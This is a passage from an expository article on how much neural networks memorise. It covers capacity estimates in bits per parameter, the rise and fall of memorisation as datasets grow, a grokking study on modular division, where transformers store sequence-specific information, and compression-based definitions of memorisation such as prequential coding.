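Basareh and colleagues also question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with careful tuning and up to 40,000 presentations per fact, and looked for the narrowest network that could memorise them all. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. But each network also had an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entity and relation and grew with the dataset, so the result doesn't show that total capacity grows exponentially with size. A 32-bit weight can't hold more than 32 bits, so the total number of weights has to grow at least in proportion to the number of random facts. The experiments do show that the rest of the network can stay small, and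 that short training can make capacity look lower than it is.

Any of these figures leaves the small Inception network plenty of room for 50,000 random labels. At 3.6 bits per weight it could hold some 36 times what they need, and even at 0.5 bits nearly five times. (The estimates come from transformers, so this is only a rough guide.)

### Real text beyond the capacity limit

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until it approached the model's capacity, then fell. The loss on new text got worse as the dataset neared capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns.

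The fall in unintended memorisation is partly a result of the method. One reference model had the same number of parameters as the tested model and was trained on the entire text collection. A tested model also trained on the entire collection is practically a copy of this reference, so its score must be close to zero whatever it has stored. The other reference was a larger model whose training data included the tested model's. It may have memorised some of the same passages, in which case the measure would miss them.

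Their extraction results support the same conclusion without a reference model. With 32-token prompts, they could extract every training sequence from models trained on very small datasets. For models trained on the largest datasets, the extraction rate for training sequences fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen ones. Models can complete unseen sequences only by predicting them, so memorisation added almost nothing to the average extraction rate on these datasets.

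Averages can hide how much a model has memorised of individual passages, though. In a model with 20 million parameters trained on more English text than it could hold, the most memorised sequences tended to contain the rarest words, and many were in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its data word for word, though this figure can't be used to tell which part.

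### Grokking and model size

In May 2026, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applied these measures to small transformers learning division modulo a prime number. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. The study tested the obvious guess that a network will memorise first whenever it can store all the answers.

The researchers measured total memorisation as the saving over random guessing. With $V$ possible labels and $n$ examples, it is

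$$M_T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\log_2 V + \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)\big).$$

This formula does not subtract general knowledge, so they estimated capacity using networks trained on random labels and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained with dropout and strong weight decay, which may help explain why this is so far below the estimate of 3.6.

For division modulo 113, half of the table contains 6,328 examples, and each answer counts as $\log_2 115$ bits because the vocabulary includes two extra symbols. Storing all these answers would take about 43,300 bits, or about 55,000 parameters. For this prime and several others, the smallest networks that got nearly all training and test examples right had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to store the answers, so they seem to have learned a rule that takes less space than the answers.

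The guess about room turned out to be wrong. Networks with capacity to spare still learned the general rule without first memorising, and only larger ones grokked. The researchers explain this as a race between two processes. They timed memorisation by training each network on an equally large set of random labels, and they timed generalisation on division itself. Memorisation time depended mostly on $f$, the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

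$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}.$$

A network with twice the necessary capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise the labels, and one with ten times the necessary capacity takes about 37. Small networks therefore generalise before they could have finished memorising. As networks get larger, memorisation speeds up more than generalisation does, until it happens first.

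Across ten primes, the predicted size, at which the two times were equal, had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking occurred in all ten runs. The predicted sizes were typically 48% too high. Still, taking them into account gave a much better estimate of where grokking begins than using only the prime, or only the size needed to store the answers. Ten primes are too few to separate the contributions of these related predictors precisely. The theory also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This limit was roughly right, with five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

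### Stored information that the total misses

Grokking also shows the main weakness of the reference-model method. After 2,000 epochs, Nanda and colleagues' network answered its training sums from stored answers. A reference model that can add gives each of those answers a probability of 1, so the network's unintended memorisation would be zero, the same as after it had learned to add. If the reference model only guessed, the network would get the maximum at both stages. No choice of reference model can distinguish the two stages, because the network gives the same answers on the training set at both.

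Probabilities can also understate what a model holds. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model to stop giving certain answers, but short prompts could still recover many of them. A code based on the model's ordinary predictions would miss these answers. Confident mistakes also distort $M_T$. With ten classes, if a network stores 99 labels out of 100 perfectly and gives the last one a probability of $10^{-100}$, its total is exactly zero. Morris and colleagues avoid this by replacing any negative estimate for an example with zero. Their figure can still err in either direction, because the reference model's code length is also an estimate.

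For image classifiers, label probabilities measure only label memorisation. They contain no direct information about whether the network has kept the pixels.

A total in bits does not show where in the network the information is, either. Nguyen and colleagues studied this by training one-layer transformers on one set of random sequences and then on another. By the end, the networks had forgotten the first set. The researchers then restored the old weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, but kept the new weights of the attention layers, which pass information between positions. Accuracy on the first set rose above chance again, so at least some of the sequence-specific information was in the feed-forward layers.

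The attention layers had learned something more general, because a simple classifier could use their output to tell new random sequences apart with more than 80% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks memorised the second set much faster than the first, and their largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after a single presentation. So training on random data can teach a network how to memorise, a skill that contains no information about any particular sequence. This also supports the idea that the image networks in Attri and Guth's experiments went through a start-up phase before storing labels at a steady rate, although the two studies used different networks and data.

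### Memorisation as the absence of compression

The philosopher David Freeborn defines memorisation by what it lacks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a hypothesis $H$ as compressing data $D$ only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where $L$ is description length. The left side includes the cost of describing the hypothesis itself. A lookup table saves nothing, because it grows with every example it records, and Freeborn calls memorisation "the limit of zero genuine compression". The 64-bit threshold rule, by contrast, replaces 10,000 labels.

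This is compatible with the definition used by Morris and colleagues, for whom a model has memorised a text if it makes the text shorter to describe. Their definition doesn't count the bits needed to describe the model, and Freeborn's does. Once somebody has a network that fits 50,000 random labels, the labels take no further bits to describe, but describing the network takes at least about 166,000. Morris and colleagues count those bits as memorised, while Freeborn sees no compression because the network's description is included in the total.

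To apply Freeborn's test to a deep network, one has to decide how to describe its weights. Listing them at 32 bits each makes almost every network fail. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, cite a network with 92.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 whose weights take more than 428 million bits in this form, over 2,500 times what the labels take. They used a far more economical method, called prequential coding:

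1. A sender and a receiver both have the images and the same training program. Only the sender has the labels.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels at the full 3.32 bits each.
3. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next batch using that network's probabilities, so well-predicted labels take few bits. The last two steps repeat until the receiver has every label.

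The receiver can then train the same final network as the sender, so the message implicitly describes the network too. For the true CIFAR-10 labels, the message was 45,300 bits long instead of 166,000. Random labels can't be compressed by this or any other method. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, later made such messages much shorter.

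The true labels therefore pass Freeborn's test, but the result is more informative about the labels and the training program than about the final weights. The receiver could put the decoded labels into a lookup table without making the message longer. The result does show that training can find a great deal of regularity in CIFAR-10, but a network with zero training error may or may not use that regularity for a given image.

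Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, turned the method into a measure of how much a network has taken from its training set. The measure is the length of the message minus the bits still needed to encode the labels using the final network. If the network fits its labels with high confidence, the measure is close to the full message length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it correlated at more than 0.9 with the generalisation gap. This makes sense because each batch tests a network on labels it has not yet trained on, much as a leave-one-out score does.

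*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts the loss that remains on new data and interprets the difference as the generalisable information the network has absorbed, as opposed to what it has memorised. With random labels, this should be about zero, since no amount of training helps on new examples.

Freeborn considers compression necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a model can compress its data using the wrong regularity. In the cows and camels example that Bayat and colleagues describe, a rule based on the background, plus a list of exceptions, fits every training label in less than half the bits of a full list of the labels. But the rule misclassifies new cows that are standing on sand.
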